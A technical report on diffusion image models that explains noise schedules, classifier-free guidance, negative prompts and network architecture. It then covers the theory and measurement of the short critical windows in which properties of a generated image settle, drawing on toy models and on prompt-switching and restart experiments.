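# When to intervene in a diffusion model: how timing and layer decide whether steering works

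## How a diffusion model makes an image and where it can be steered

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, usually dozens of them. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX work this way. Because the image forms gradually, people can intervene during the process by changing the prompt, strengthening its influence, steering away from unwanted content, or editing the network's internal state. Whether an intervention works depends a good deal on when it happens and which part of the network it affects.

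### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from ordinary pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$ and add Gaussian noise (a random amount for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x_\sigma = x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The number $\sigma$ is the noise level. The network receives the noisy image and $\sigma$, and is trained to predict the clean image by minimising the squared error. It cannot recover the clean image exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The output with the smallest expected error is the average of those clean images, weighted by how probable each one is. This average is called the clean estimate and written $D(x,\sigma)$.

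At high noise, almost any training image could have produced the noisy input, so the estimate of the clean image is close to the mean of the dataset. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) computed the ideal estimate for a set of small photographs and found that it changes mostly within a fairly narrow range of noise levels. This is an early hint of critical windows, the short ranges in which one property of an image settles.

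To generate, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network repeatedly) lowers the noise from $\sigma$ to some smaller $\sigma'$ and blends in a bit of the clean estimate. In its simplest form one denoising step is

$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right) D(x,\sigma)$$

If the noise level falls from 10 to 8, the new picture is 80% the old one and 20% the clean estimate. The network then runs on the new picture and produces a slightly sharper estimate, which is used in the next step. An ordinary model needs many steps because jumping straight to $\sigma' = 0$ would return the current clean estimate, which is still blurry. An intervention at one step changes that step's estimate and so alters the picture passed to later steps, which may amplify the change or erase it.

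In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image. Stochastic samplers add fresh noise during sampling. Karras and colleagues explain that this helps correct errors from earlier steps. It also means that two runs from the same half-finished image can end differently. With both kinds of sampler, the image forms in a familiar order, which *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) describes as a blur of colour, then a rough layout, then an object, then fine texture.

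Most current systems denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion. A separately trained autoencoder compresses a colour image of 256×256 pixels into a 32×32 grid with four numbers in each cell. Diffusion runs on this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The half-finished image that an intervention changes is normally this grid.

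### Noise level and step number

The list of noise levels that a sampler visits is its schedule. Karras and colleagues showed that the schedule is largely a free choice at sampling time: the same trained network runs under many of them. Their own formula spaces $N$ steps between a highest and a lowest noise level,

$$\sigma_i = \left(\sigma_{\max}^{1/\rho} + \tfrac{i}{N-1}\left(\sigma_{\min}^{1/\rho}-\sigma_{\max}^{1/\rho}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

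where $i$ counts from 0 and a larger $\rho$ packs more of the steps into low noise. They used $\rho = 7$, though $\rho = 3$ spreads the numerical error more evenly over the steps. As $\rho$ grows without limit, each step divides the noise by the same factor, a spacing that *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) includes among its tested schedules. Putting 30 steps between $\sigma = 80$ and $\sigma = 0.002$ gives these noise levels:

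| Start of step | $\rho = 3$ | $\rho = 7$ | Equal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 of 30 | 52 | 36 | 19 |
| 16 of 30 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 |

Just past the halfway point, the schedules' noise levels differ by a factor of thirty. The pixel values in this setting have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so noise of 9.9 hides the picture, while noise of 0.33 leaves much of it visible. With the same network and the same number of steps, a prompt change at step 16 would act on almost pure noise under one schedule and on a nearly finished image under the other.

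Other models start at different noise levels. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) uses a 32-step setup for Stable Diffusion XL in which the first three levels are 14.61, 13.41 and 12.28. The paper also gives direct evidence that noise level is a better coordinate than step number. When the number of steps on one model was halved or doubled, the best range of noise levels for guidance stayed the same, but the corresponding step numbers changed. Comparing noise levels between models still takes some care, because $\sigma$ is in the units of the data and two models may scale their data differently.

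Newer systems often describe the process as flow matching. The idea is the same, with a different path between noise and image. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the work behind Stable Diffusion 3, used a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t = 1$ is pure noise and $t = 0$ is the finished image. The network outputs a velocity, its prediction of $\varepsilon - x_0$, and subtracting $t$ times the velocity from $z_t$ gives the clean estimate. Dividing the formula by $1-t$ turns it into the earlier one with $\sigma = t/(1-t)$, so $t = 0.5$ corresponds to $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 0.9$ to $\sigma = 9$. When the path is straight and noise is paired with images at random, flow matching is equivalent to a diffusion model (*Compression as Adaptation*, 2026). A noise level reported for an older model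 can therefore be converted to a flow model's $t$, though two networks trained differently may not behave alike at the same noise level.

In this report, "early" means high noise and "late" means low noise. Timestep numbering varies between papers. Some count time upwards from noise to image, and Karras and colleagues write $x_0$ for the initial noise, while most others use it for the clean image.

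Image size matters too. A large picture has more pixels showing the same content, so their average reveals more through the noise, and it takes more noise to hide the layout. Esser and colleagues compensate with a shift,

$$t' = \frac{\alpha t}{1+(\alpha-1)t}$$

which has the effect of multiplying $\sigma$ by $\alpha$. They chose $\alpha = 3$ for images of 1024×1024 pixels after human raters showed a strong preference for shifts above 1.5. With 30 evenly spaced steps, step 5 starts at $t = 0.87$ before the shift and $t = 0.95$ after it.

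FLUX.1 increases the shift with image size. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIDE* that extending its default rule to 4096×4096 pixels with 28 steps would keep the image almost pure noise ($t$ near 1) for the first 27 steps and leave nearly all the denoising to the last. An instruction such as "apply from step 5 of 30" therefore means little without the schedule and the image size.

### Guidance and negative prompts

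Giving the network a prompt is usually not enough to get a crisp picture that follows it. Practically every large image generator adds classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developers drop the prompt at random, commonly for 10–20% of examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. During generation it runs both ways at each step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

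$$\text{guided} = \text{without} + w\,(\text{with} - \text{without})$$

If an image were a single number, with a prediction of 2 with the prompt, a prediction of 1 without it and a weight $w$ of 3, the guided prediction would be $1 + 3 \times (2-1) = 4$. This is outside the range between the two predictions because guidance is meant to exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. A weight of 1 returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, 2, and a weight of 0 returns the prediction without the prompt, 1.

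Papers write the guidance weight in two ways. Ho and Salimans use $(1+w)\,\text{with} - w\,\text{without}$, where no guidance is $w = 0$ and the example above has a weight of 2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use $w\,\text{with} + (1-w)\,\text{without}$, where no guidance is $w = 1$, and the weights below follow this form. A reported "weight of 2" can thus mean two different strengths. In either form, the guided result is the same whether the network predicts the noise, the clean image or the velocity, because the two multipliers always add up to one.

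The method is motivated by Bayes' rule. The difference between the two predictions points roughly in the direction that makes the half-finished image easier to recognise as a match for the prompt. This is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans note, the difference for a real trained network is not in general the gradient of any classifier. A higher weight makes the outputs for one prompt more alike. Most earlier work kept the weight constant across all steps, according to *C²FG* (2026), but the formula allows it to vary.

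A negative prompt is text naming what should not appear. It takes the place of the empty prompt:

$$\text{guided} = \text{negative} + w\,(\text{positive} - \text{negative})$$

A typical negative prompt is an object to leave out or a stock phrase such as "bad quality, deformed". Suppose the negative prompt raises the second prediction from 1 to 1.5. The result is then $1.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3$, compared with 4 for the empty prompt. The drop equals $w - 1$ times the difference between the negative and empty predictions, here $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

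If the word "glasses" barely alters the network's prediction at some noise level, using it as a negative prompt there has almost no effect at any ordinary weight. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the positive and negative runs process the same noisy picture separately and are combined only by the subtraction at the end of each step. The negative run can therefore respond to an object in the positive prompt only through what has already appeared in the picture.

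### Inside the network

Most diffusion models use one of two network designs. Earlier systems, such as Stable Diffusion XL and Google's Imagen, use a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the picture to progressively coarser grids, a middle block works on the coarsest one, and its up blocks restore the original size. Skip connections carry the output of each down block directly to the up block of matching resolution, so fine detail can bypass the middle block and any edits made there.

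Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. It cuts the compressed image into small patches (a 32×32 grid gives 256 patches of 2×2) and passes them as a sequence through a stack of similar blocks. Their largest model has 28 blocks, all of the same width. It has no coarse middle and, in the basic design, no long skip connections, though *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists variants that add them. Liu and colleagues describe the transformer as the most popular design in recent leading models, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. For steering, a U-Net block's resolution gives a first clue to what the block handles, but a transformer block has only its place in the stack, so its role has to be found by experiment.

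The prompt has to enter somewhere, and in the U-Nets of Rombach and colleagues it enters through cross-attention:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each location in the image produces a query ($Q$), and each piece of the prompt produces a key ($K$) and a value ($V$). The layer compares the query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and passes the location the weighted average of the values. A patch that is turning into a face can give a large weight to the word "woman" and almost none to "beach". Researchers also use the weights as a map to measure where each word affects the image.

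The position of these layers varies between models. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) reports that Imagen chains three models. The first, which generates a 64×64 image, has these layers in both the down and up blocks, while the final upscaling model has them only in the bottleneck.

In Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues replace separate cross-attention with attention over a single sequence of text and image pieces, so the image also changes the representation of the text from block to block. An editing method built for cross-attention has to find the corresponding part of a larger attention matrix, where the text is no longer a fixed input. Attention is also divided between the text and the image, so the prompt's influence fades as the number of image pieces grows. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 image pieces at 1024×1024 pixels and 65,536 at 4096×4096,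 while the prompt stays the same length.

### The handles and the meaning of control

Steering methods act at different points within a step. Changing the prompt changes the text input to the attention layers. The guidance weight takes effect after the network has run, when its two predictions are combined, and a negative prompt changes the text used for one of those predictions. Some safety methods add a repulsion term, which pushes the half-finished image away from stored examples of unsafe images. Activation steering shifts the activations of chosen layers along a direction linked to a concept. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often name, are one source of such directions. Each of these methods can be applied at some steps and not at others.

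An intervention counts as control only if it changes the intended property, leaves the other properties as they would have been, and maintains image quality. The first condition alone is too easy to meet, since a filter that turns every picture solid grey removes all nudity along with everything else. Ban and colleagues pursue the harder goal of deleting an unwanted object while keeping as much of the rest of the picture as possible.

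We can test whether an intervention leaves other features as they would have been by running the same starting noise through a deterministic sampler with and without the intervention. A strong constant guidance weight often fails this test. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show an origami dachshund whose head moves as the weight rises, although nobody asked for a new pose. They also find that high weights oversaturate the colours.

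Quality is harder to measure. The usual metric is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of many generated images, often 50,000, with those of real ones; lower is better. Khilar steered a model trained on small photographs towards the right proportions of each class, and the FID did not get worse, which is good evidence on the first and third conditions. But because FID describes a whole set of images, it cannot show whether any single picture kept its composition. That requires comparing each steered picture with its unsteered version.

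## Why choices are settled in short windows

The noise level falls gradually during generation, yet some properties of the image go from undecided to fixed within a few steps. The reason is visible even in a toy problem where each "image" is a single number and the training data form two clusters.

### Two clusters on a line

Half the data lie around $+\mu$ and half around $-\mu$, and each cluster is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Noise of level $\sigma$ widens both curves to a variance of $1+\sigma^2$ but leaves their centres in place. The log-odds that a noisy point $x$ came from the right-hand cluster (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other) follow from the heights of the two curves at $x$:

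$$\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2(1+\sigma^2)}=\frac{2\mu x}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With $\mu = 20$ and a noisy point at $x = 20$, this gives:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Log-odds at $x=20$ | Probability of right-hand cluster | Share of all noisy points that look more like the wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.12 | 53% | 40% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 62% | 31% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 16% |
| 10 | 8 | 99.96% | 2.3% |
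| 5 | 31 | nearly 100% | 0.004% |

Halving the noise roughly quadruples the log-odds, so most of the change from a slight preference to near certainty happens between $\sigma = 40$ and $\sigma = 10$, around $\sigma = \mu$. A 30-step schedule from 80 to 0.002 covers that range in about four steps with equal ratios between noise levels, or six with $\rho = 7$. If the network is perfect and the sampler stochastic, generation restarted from $x$ ends in the right-hand cluster with exactly the probability in the third column. Khilar calls this probability the committor.

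The clean estimate shows how the choice comes about. When $\sigma$ is well above 1, it is close to

$$D(x,\sigma)\approx\mu\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu x}{1+\sigma^2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Take a point slightly right of centre, at $x = 1$. At $\sigma = 40$ its clean estimate is 0.25, so blending in the estimate pulls the point back towards the middle. At $\sigma = 10$ the estimate is 3.9. The step now pushes the point outwards, the next estimate is larger still, and a small lead grows into a commitment. The changeover at the centre comes at $\sigma^2 = \mu^2 - 1$, just under 20 here. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, derive the same value as the noise level at which the distribution of noisy points splits from one hump into two.

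### From two clusters to a theorem

Real images have a more complicated distribution than two bell curves. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) analyses a more general experiment, which takes samples with some property, such as pictures of brown cats, adds noise up to a chosen level, and denoises them with the full model. With little noise, the results are still brown cats, while with a great deal they may be images of anything. In between, there may be a range of noise levels where the results are cats of any colour, and the paper's theorem gives conditions under which this range exists.

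It measures how different two distributions are by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the range has two ends:

- The lower end is the least noise at which noisy brown cats and noisy cats in general are within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
- The upper end is the most noise at which every kind of cat is still at a distance of at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ from every kind of non-cat.

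Between the noise level that erases a cat's colour and the higher level that erases the cat itself, the denoised output is close to a random cat. Generation goes from high noise to low, so in this range "cat" is already fixed while the colour is still open.

Li and Chen assume a perfect network, continuous time and data made of strongly log-concave components, meaning single humps whose tails are at least as thin as a bell curve's. A class such as "cat" may consist of many humps, which makes the last assumption less restrictive. But their error bound contains terms that grow with the dimension of the data, which is a problem for images.

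Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, remove both the assumption about humps and the dependence on dimension. Their proof is short. Once noise has made brown cats and cats nearly indistinguishable, running the same denoiser on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The full model could still turn a noisy cat into a non-cat, but only to the extent that noisy cats and non-cats overlap, which the upper end keeps small. Adding the two errors gives a total of at most

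$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $W$ is the probability of everything outside the target group divided by the probability of the group. If cats make up half of the outputs, the bound is $1.7\varepsilon$. If they make up 1%, it is $71\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is weak for rare properties unless the separation is extremely good. Nothing ensures that the lower end is below the upper one either. When it is not, the theorem gives no information.

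A critical window lies between two such ranges. Above it, a sample that started in one subgroup can come back as any member of the larger group, while below it the sample returns to its own subgroup. For the two clusters, Li and colleagues place the window around $\ln\|\mu\|$ in their time variable, which corresponds to $\sigma \approx \|\mu\|$. With $\mu = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formulas put the ends at $\sigma$ of about 5 and 400. Computing the overlap of the bell curves exactly narrows this to about 8 and 79, which still differ by a factor of ten. The formulas therefore give safe outer bounds on the window, but not its precise ends.

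The result is useful because the ratio between the noise levels at the two ends of the window does not grow with the dimension. Directions in which the two clusters look alike add the same noise to both and cancel out of the log-odds, so only the distance between the centres matters. A larger picture may increase that distance and move the whole window to higher noise, which is why Stable Diffusion 3 shifts its schedule for large images.

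### Why coarse choices come first

Li and Chen illustrate nested choices with four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The left and right pairs are 30,000 apart, and the clusters within each pair are 200 apart. Each choice settles when the noise is near half the distance between the options, so the choice of pair settles around $\sigma = 15{,}000$ and the choice of cluster within the pair settles around $\sigma = 100$. A point noised to $\sigma = 1{,}000$ and then denoised returns to its original pair but may land in either cluster. In their simulation, the cluster memberships matched the calculated bounds.

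They prove a version of this for a tree of equally large Gaussian clusters, in which groups are further apart than the members within them. Each of a series of noise levels then preserves the choices down to one branching of the tree and erases the finer ones. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) describes the same structure informally. As noise increases, the peaks of the distribution merge into fewer, broader ones, and tracing the mergers gives a tree.

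Paths usually branch two ways. Causin and Marta show that $K$ bell-curve clusters can cause splitting in at most $K-1$ directions at any one point, and near a boundary usually only two clusters have non-negligible probability. A dataset with many classes can therefore behave locally like the two-class example.

"Coarse" here means far apart in the space where the model denoises, whether pixels or a compressed grid, and not necessarily important to a viewer. A change of background would count as coarse, and a gun that covers a few patches would count as a fine detail. The order in which choices settle also depends on the kind of corruption. Gaussian noise hides small differences before large ones, but Li and colleagues construct a process that masks parts of the data in a chosen sequence, so the designer controls the order.

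### The same event as a phase transition

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) had reached a similar picture through physics in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*. They treat the half-finished sample as a ball rolling in a landscape that changes with time. At high noise, the landscape has one valley in the middle. Later, the middle becomes a ridge with a valley on either side, and the ball must roll into one of them, though neither is favoured. A magnet cooled below its critical temperature behaves similarly, and the equation for the valleys closely resembles the standard one for magnetisation.

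On this account, random fluctuations matter most near the changeover, because the single valley pulls them back to the middle before that point and the nearest valley absorbs them afterward. With a deterministic sampler, the sign of the starting noise already fixes the outcome in the two-cluster case. The window is then the period when a modest outside change can still flip that outcome.

The split can be read off the log-density of the noisy points near the centre. With $v = 1+\sigma^2$,

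$$\log p(x)\approx \text{const}+\frac{\mu^2-v}{2v^2}\,x^2-\frac{\mu^4}{12v^4}\,x^4$$

The $x^2$ term is negative at high noise, which gives one hump, and turns positive when $v$ falls below $\mu^2$, which gives two. Biroli, Mézard and colleagues call this split speciation, and *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) restates their criterion as this kind of change in curvature. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a more general criterion from Achilli and colleagues, under which speciation occurs when the average evidence for a class becomes comparable to its fluctuations from sample to sample. For the two clusters, the average log-odds are $2\mu^2/v$ and their standard deviation is $2\mu/\sqrt v$. These are equal at $v = \mu^2$, where the hump splits.

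Other definitions give somewhat different times. For two data points at ±1, Raya and Ambrogioni find that the middle of the landscape becomes unstable when the share of the original signal left in the noisy sample reaches 0.6436. That converts to $\sigma \approx 1.19$, while the density splits at $\sigma = 1$. Causin and Marta attribute the gap to the sampler's movement, which can start to diverge before the density has two humps. The noise level at which this happens depends on the sampler and its schedule. With the same scaling, their equations for a deterministic sampler give no threshold, because the middle is always unstable. The density split is therefore the better reference point for comparing samplers.

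Raya and Ambrogioni also tested the idea on trained models by skipping the beginning of generation. If early fluctuations fade, starting late from plain Gaussian noise should do little harm as long as the start comes before the first critical point. On every dataset they tried, FID stayed roughly level up to a threshold and then worsened sharply. Starting late from a suitable Gaussian even helped a 10-step deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lowering FID from 19.79 to 15.98. These tests used small images generated without text prompts. The layout of large images is settled at much higher noise, so the first steps of a text-to-image model may still matter.

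### Unequal classes

If the clusters differ in size, the larger one starts with an advantage. For weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ the log-odds become

$$\frac{2\mu x}{1+\sigma^2}+\log\frac{w_+}{w_-}$$

With an 80/20 split, the extra term is 1.39. The noise-dependent term is small at high noise, so the odds favor the larger cluster for nearly every point. With $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma = 40$, the odds favor the larger cluster for about 81% of the noisy points that came from the smaller one. This falls to 38% at $\sigma = 20$ and 5% at $\sigma = 10$.

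When the classes are unequal, the hump drifts towards the majority class and becomes that class's hump, and the minority appears later as a separate hump. Mathematicians call this a fold, and the symmetric split a pitchfork. In Khilar's worked example with an 80/20 split, the second hump appears when the noise variance is 0.45 times $\mu^2$, or at $\sigma \approx 13$ instead of the 20 for equal classes. Even a 54/46 split lowers this noise level to about 18. With the 80/20 split, a perfect sampler still produces the smaller class 20% of the time, but most half-finished samples default to the majority until fairly late.

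Causin and Marta prove that the fold is the normal case and that a pitchfork requires exact mirror symmetry in the data. This matched the results for pairs of clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures. The pairs split by folds, and the pitchfork appeared only after the data was artificially made symmetric.

### How far the theory reaches

This explanation applies only when the clusters are separate. If $\mu$ is 1 or less in the toy problem, the two bell curves overlap so much that the density never splits into two peaks. Many visual properties have no clusters at all. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should take less noise to turn red or yellow than to turn purple, and acknowledge that their theorems cannot capture such gradual change. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in hierarchical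 data, where the class changes sharply while low-level features vary smoothly. It is therefore reasonable to expect a short window for whether an image shows a cat or a dog, but not for the exact shade of the fur.

The network's errors also affect these windows. Li and colleagues' theorem concerns the distribution that the sampler produces, so a badly trained model has its own windows, which may differ from the data's. (The theorem excludes consistency models, which turn noise into an image in a single pass.) In the Fashion-MNIST tests, small networks failed to separate the classes at all, even though their overall error was small. Causin and Marta's explanation is that, to first order, an error moves the split only through its component along the direction that separates the two options. Guidance alters the network's prediction in the same way, so a push along that direction can have a large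 effect near the split, while an equally strong push in another direction hardly affects the choice.

Knowing when a choice settles doesn't guarantee that an intervention at that time will work cleanly. Moving the point at $x = 20$ back to the middle, where both clusters are equally likely, requires a shift of half the noise level at $\sigma = 40$, twice the noise level at $\sigma = 10$ and ten times the noise level at $\sigma = 2$. At $\sigma = 2$, the middle lies almost nine standard deviations from either cluster. The network has seen practically no training examples there, so its clean estimate may be poor and the picture may come out damaged. Intervening early avoids this problem but leaves later steps more room to undo the change. Guarantees about the intervention itself require other tools, such as the control-barrier theorem for safety guidance.

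Khilar tested the effect of correcting class proportions during only part of generation, in a six-class toy problem with a known solution. For one choice of dividing noise level, correcting only above it achieved 79% of the full effect, and correcting only below it achieved 43%. An early correction, at high noise, moves unfinished samples towards the wanted classes, but many can still end up in other classes once it stops. A late correction can only shift probability among the classes still possible for each sample.

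## Measuring when each part of an image is settled

In the two-cluster example, a formula gives the noise level at which the choice settles. No such formula exists for a trained image model, so researchers restart half-finished images, switch the prompt midway, or score the clean estimate at each step. These approaches measure different things: whether a property is visible in the clean estimate, whether it can be predicted from the half-finished image, or whether intervening can still change it.

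In the two-cluster example, with clusters at ±20, the noisy point $x = 1$ at $\sigma = 40$ shows how much these can differ. Its clean estimate is 0.25, which resembles neither cluster, so the choice is not visible. A stochastic sampler takes the point to the right-hand cluster 50.6% of the time. A deterministic sampler takes it there every time, so the outcome is predictable, but moving the point left by slightly more than 1, about a fortieth of the noise level, sends it to the other cluster.

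### Restarting half-finished images

Khilar measured predictability on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. The model was EDM, the network that Karras and colleagues released, in the version that takes no class label. The experiment has four steps:

1. Generate 320 images with a stochastic sampler and save each one at 12 noise levels between $\sigma = 7.95$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, each about 1.5 times lower than the one before.
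2. Restart generation 12 times from every saved state, with fresh random noise each time. This gives 46,080 finished images.
3. Label the finished images with a separate classifier, which is 98.4% accurate on real test pictures.
4. Call a choice settled once no more than one restart in 12 departs from the original run's outcome, provided the same holds at all the lower noise levels.

By this rule, whether an image would show a vehicle or an animal was settled at a median noise level of $\sigma = 2.4$, and its exact class at a median of $\sigma = 1.1$. At $\sigma = 2.4$ the noise is nearly five times as strong as the picture, so a person looking at the half-finished image would see little but static.

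Twelve restarts give only a rough estimate for any one image. An image with a 90% chance of ending as a horse passes a single 11-of-12 check about 66% of the time, and one with an 80% chance still passes 27% of the time. Khilar therefore also pooled the restarts for each pair of classes. Among images that end as a cat or a deer, for example, the cross-over rate is the share of restarts landing in the pair that switch to the other animal. A pair counts as settled once this rate stays below a threshold:

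| Cross-over threshold | Vehicle or animal | Two vehicles | Two animals | First column divided by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 | 1.8 |

The noise level at which a class settles more than doubles between the strictest and the loosest threshold, so a single figure means little without its threshold. The order is much more reliable, as the choice between vehicle and animal settles first in every row. It does so at about twice the noise level of the choice between two animals, although a factor of two spans fewer than two of the saved noise levels.

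Another method takes less compute because it needs no restarts. Khilar trained a classifier on noisy images and looked for the noise level at which its scores for two classes split into two humps. This ranked the pairs in a similar order to the restarts (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88), but the timing was unreliable. Passing the same scores through an S-shaped function changed the noise level of the splits by a median factor of 4.5. With the raw scores, vehicle-or-animal pairs split at 5.8 times the noise level of animal pairs, a much larger gap than the restarts show. The scores for cats and dogs never split into two humps.

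Restart results depend on both the network and its sampler. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of every class, but EDM generates too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. With the standard 18-step deterministic sampler, class frequencies were off by about 10% on average. A stochastic sampler with 256 steps, which is few for a method that keeps adding noise, raised this to between 12% and 17%. Khilar calls this a rough doubling, but the figures give a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and part of each measured imbalance is due to chance. Using 512 steps reduced the imbalance to 13%, and 1,024 steps gave no further improvement. The classifier first detects the skew between $\sigma = 2.4$ and $\sigma = 1.6$, while the choice between vehicle and animal is being settled. The skew may begin earlier, since the classifier is weak at high noise.

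The training set does not determine the timing either. DDPM, an older model trained on the same pictures, separated pairs of classes at about 0.8 times the noise level predicted from the data, even after Khilar corrected for its class proportions.

With a deterministic sampler, restarting is pointless because every restart gives the same image. With a stochastic sampler, the outcome is unpredictable only if the noise still to come is unknown. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two runs with different starting noise end in consistent images if the sampler injects the same noise into both. The runs converge late, and their intermediate states show many different faces. Anyone who controls the random seed may therefore be able to determine the outcome before it is visible in the half-finished image.

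CIFAR-10 labels don't cover details such as wall colour or furniture. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* extends the measurement to such details in Stable Diffusion 1.5, without restarts. At each step, the method compares how well the network's predictions under two prompts explain the move to the next state, and adds the result to a running log-odds. Averaging over many runs gives the remaining uncertainty about which prompt produced the image. When details were added to the prompt "a wooden chair", blue walls and a black-and-white style became identifiable at higher noise than a window or a cat. The estimate relies on the network's own predictions, so if these are biased at some noise levels, the estimated timing will be too.

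### Switching the prompt midway

Finding out whether a property can still be changed requires trying to change it. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start generating from a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switch partway to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the finished image is old. Repeating this for every possible switching step and 100 random seeds gives a curve of how often switching at each step produces an old person.

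The researchers tested about 800 concept descriptions, placing each concept in eight contexts, on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Some seeds produce a concept, such as an old person, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers discarded these seeds, and where too few remained, they also used the concept as a negative prompt during the first part of the run. The curves therefore describe images that were heading away from the concept.

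The main statistic is the crossing time, the latest point at which the switch still succeeds in 50% (or 70%) of runs. Time is measured from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. Weather, season, time of day, colour and style settle first, and their curves are steep. Age and gender settle around the middle. Accessories such as glasses are the last human property to settle, with a 50% crossing time of 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Stable Diffusion XL, a switch made after 59% of the steps would therefore still add the accessory half the time. Rewording the starting prompt hardly changed the shape of the curves, and four different vision-language models gave similar results for animals.

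Averages over a category hide a strong effect of context. In Stable Diffusion XL, a baby can be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs can be added later to a hospital than to a street. A cat can be added to a living room later than a horse can. The two-cluster problem with unequal classes offers a possible explanation. The likelier option starts with an advantage in the log-odds, so an equally strong push towards the unlikely one has to begin sooner. The curves also reflect the model's general ability to draw something, as well as timing. For "creative" and "art", success was only about 80% even when the switch came near the beginning, so the 70% mark was close to the highest success rate available.

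Sammani and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and then dropping it. Removal usually stopped working much earlier than insertion. The cutoff also varied with the kind of concept, and they found the measure too unstable to use as their main one. They suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it. Another likely reason is that the prompt without the concept still allows it. "A photo of a person" can describe an old person, so dropping "old" gives the model little reason to make the face younger. An insertion curve is therefore a poor guide to when unwanted content can still be removed.

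Switching prompts late can still change an object's identity after the scene around it has formed. To generate a wolf and a bat at midday, *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) starts with a dog and a bird and switches to the intended animals later, which produces the right animals in daylight. The opposite order would not help, because layout and overall shape cannot be revised once they have formed. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for pairs of prompts that produce very different pictures. Switching too early almost erases the first prompt, and switching too late leaves little of the second.

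Sammani and colleagues turned their curves into an editing method: choose a success rate, find the matching step and switch there. They compared it with two existing editors, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. The scores come from CLIP, a network trained to place matching pictures and captions close together. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Similarity to the original image | Match with the new prompt | Change goes in the intended direction |
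|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 60% | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at 70% | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

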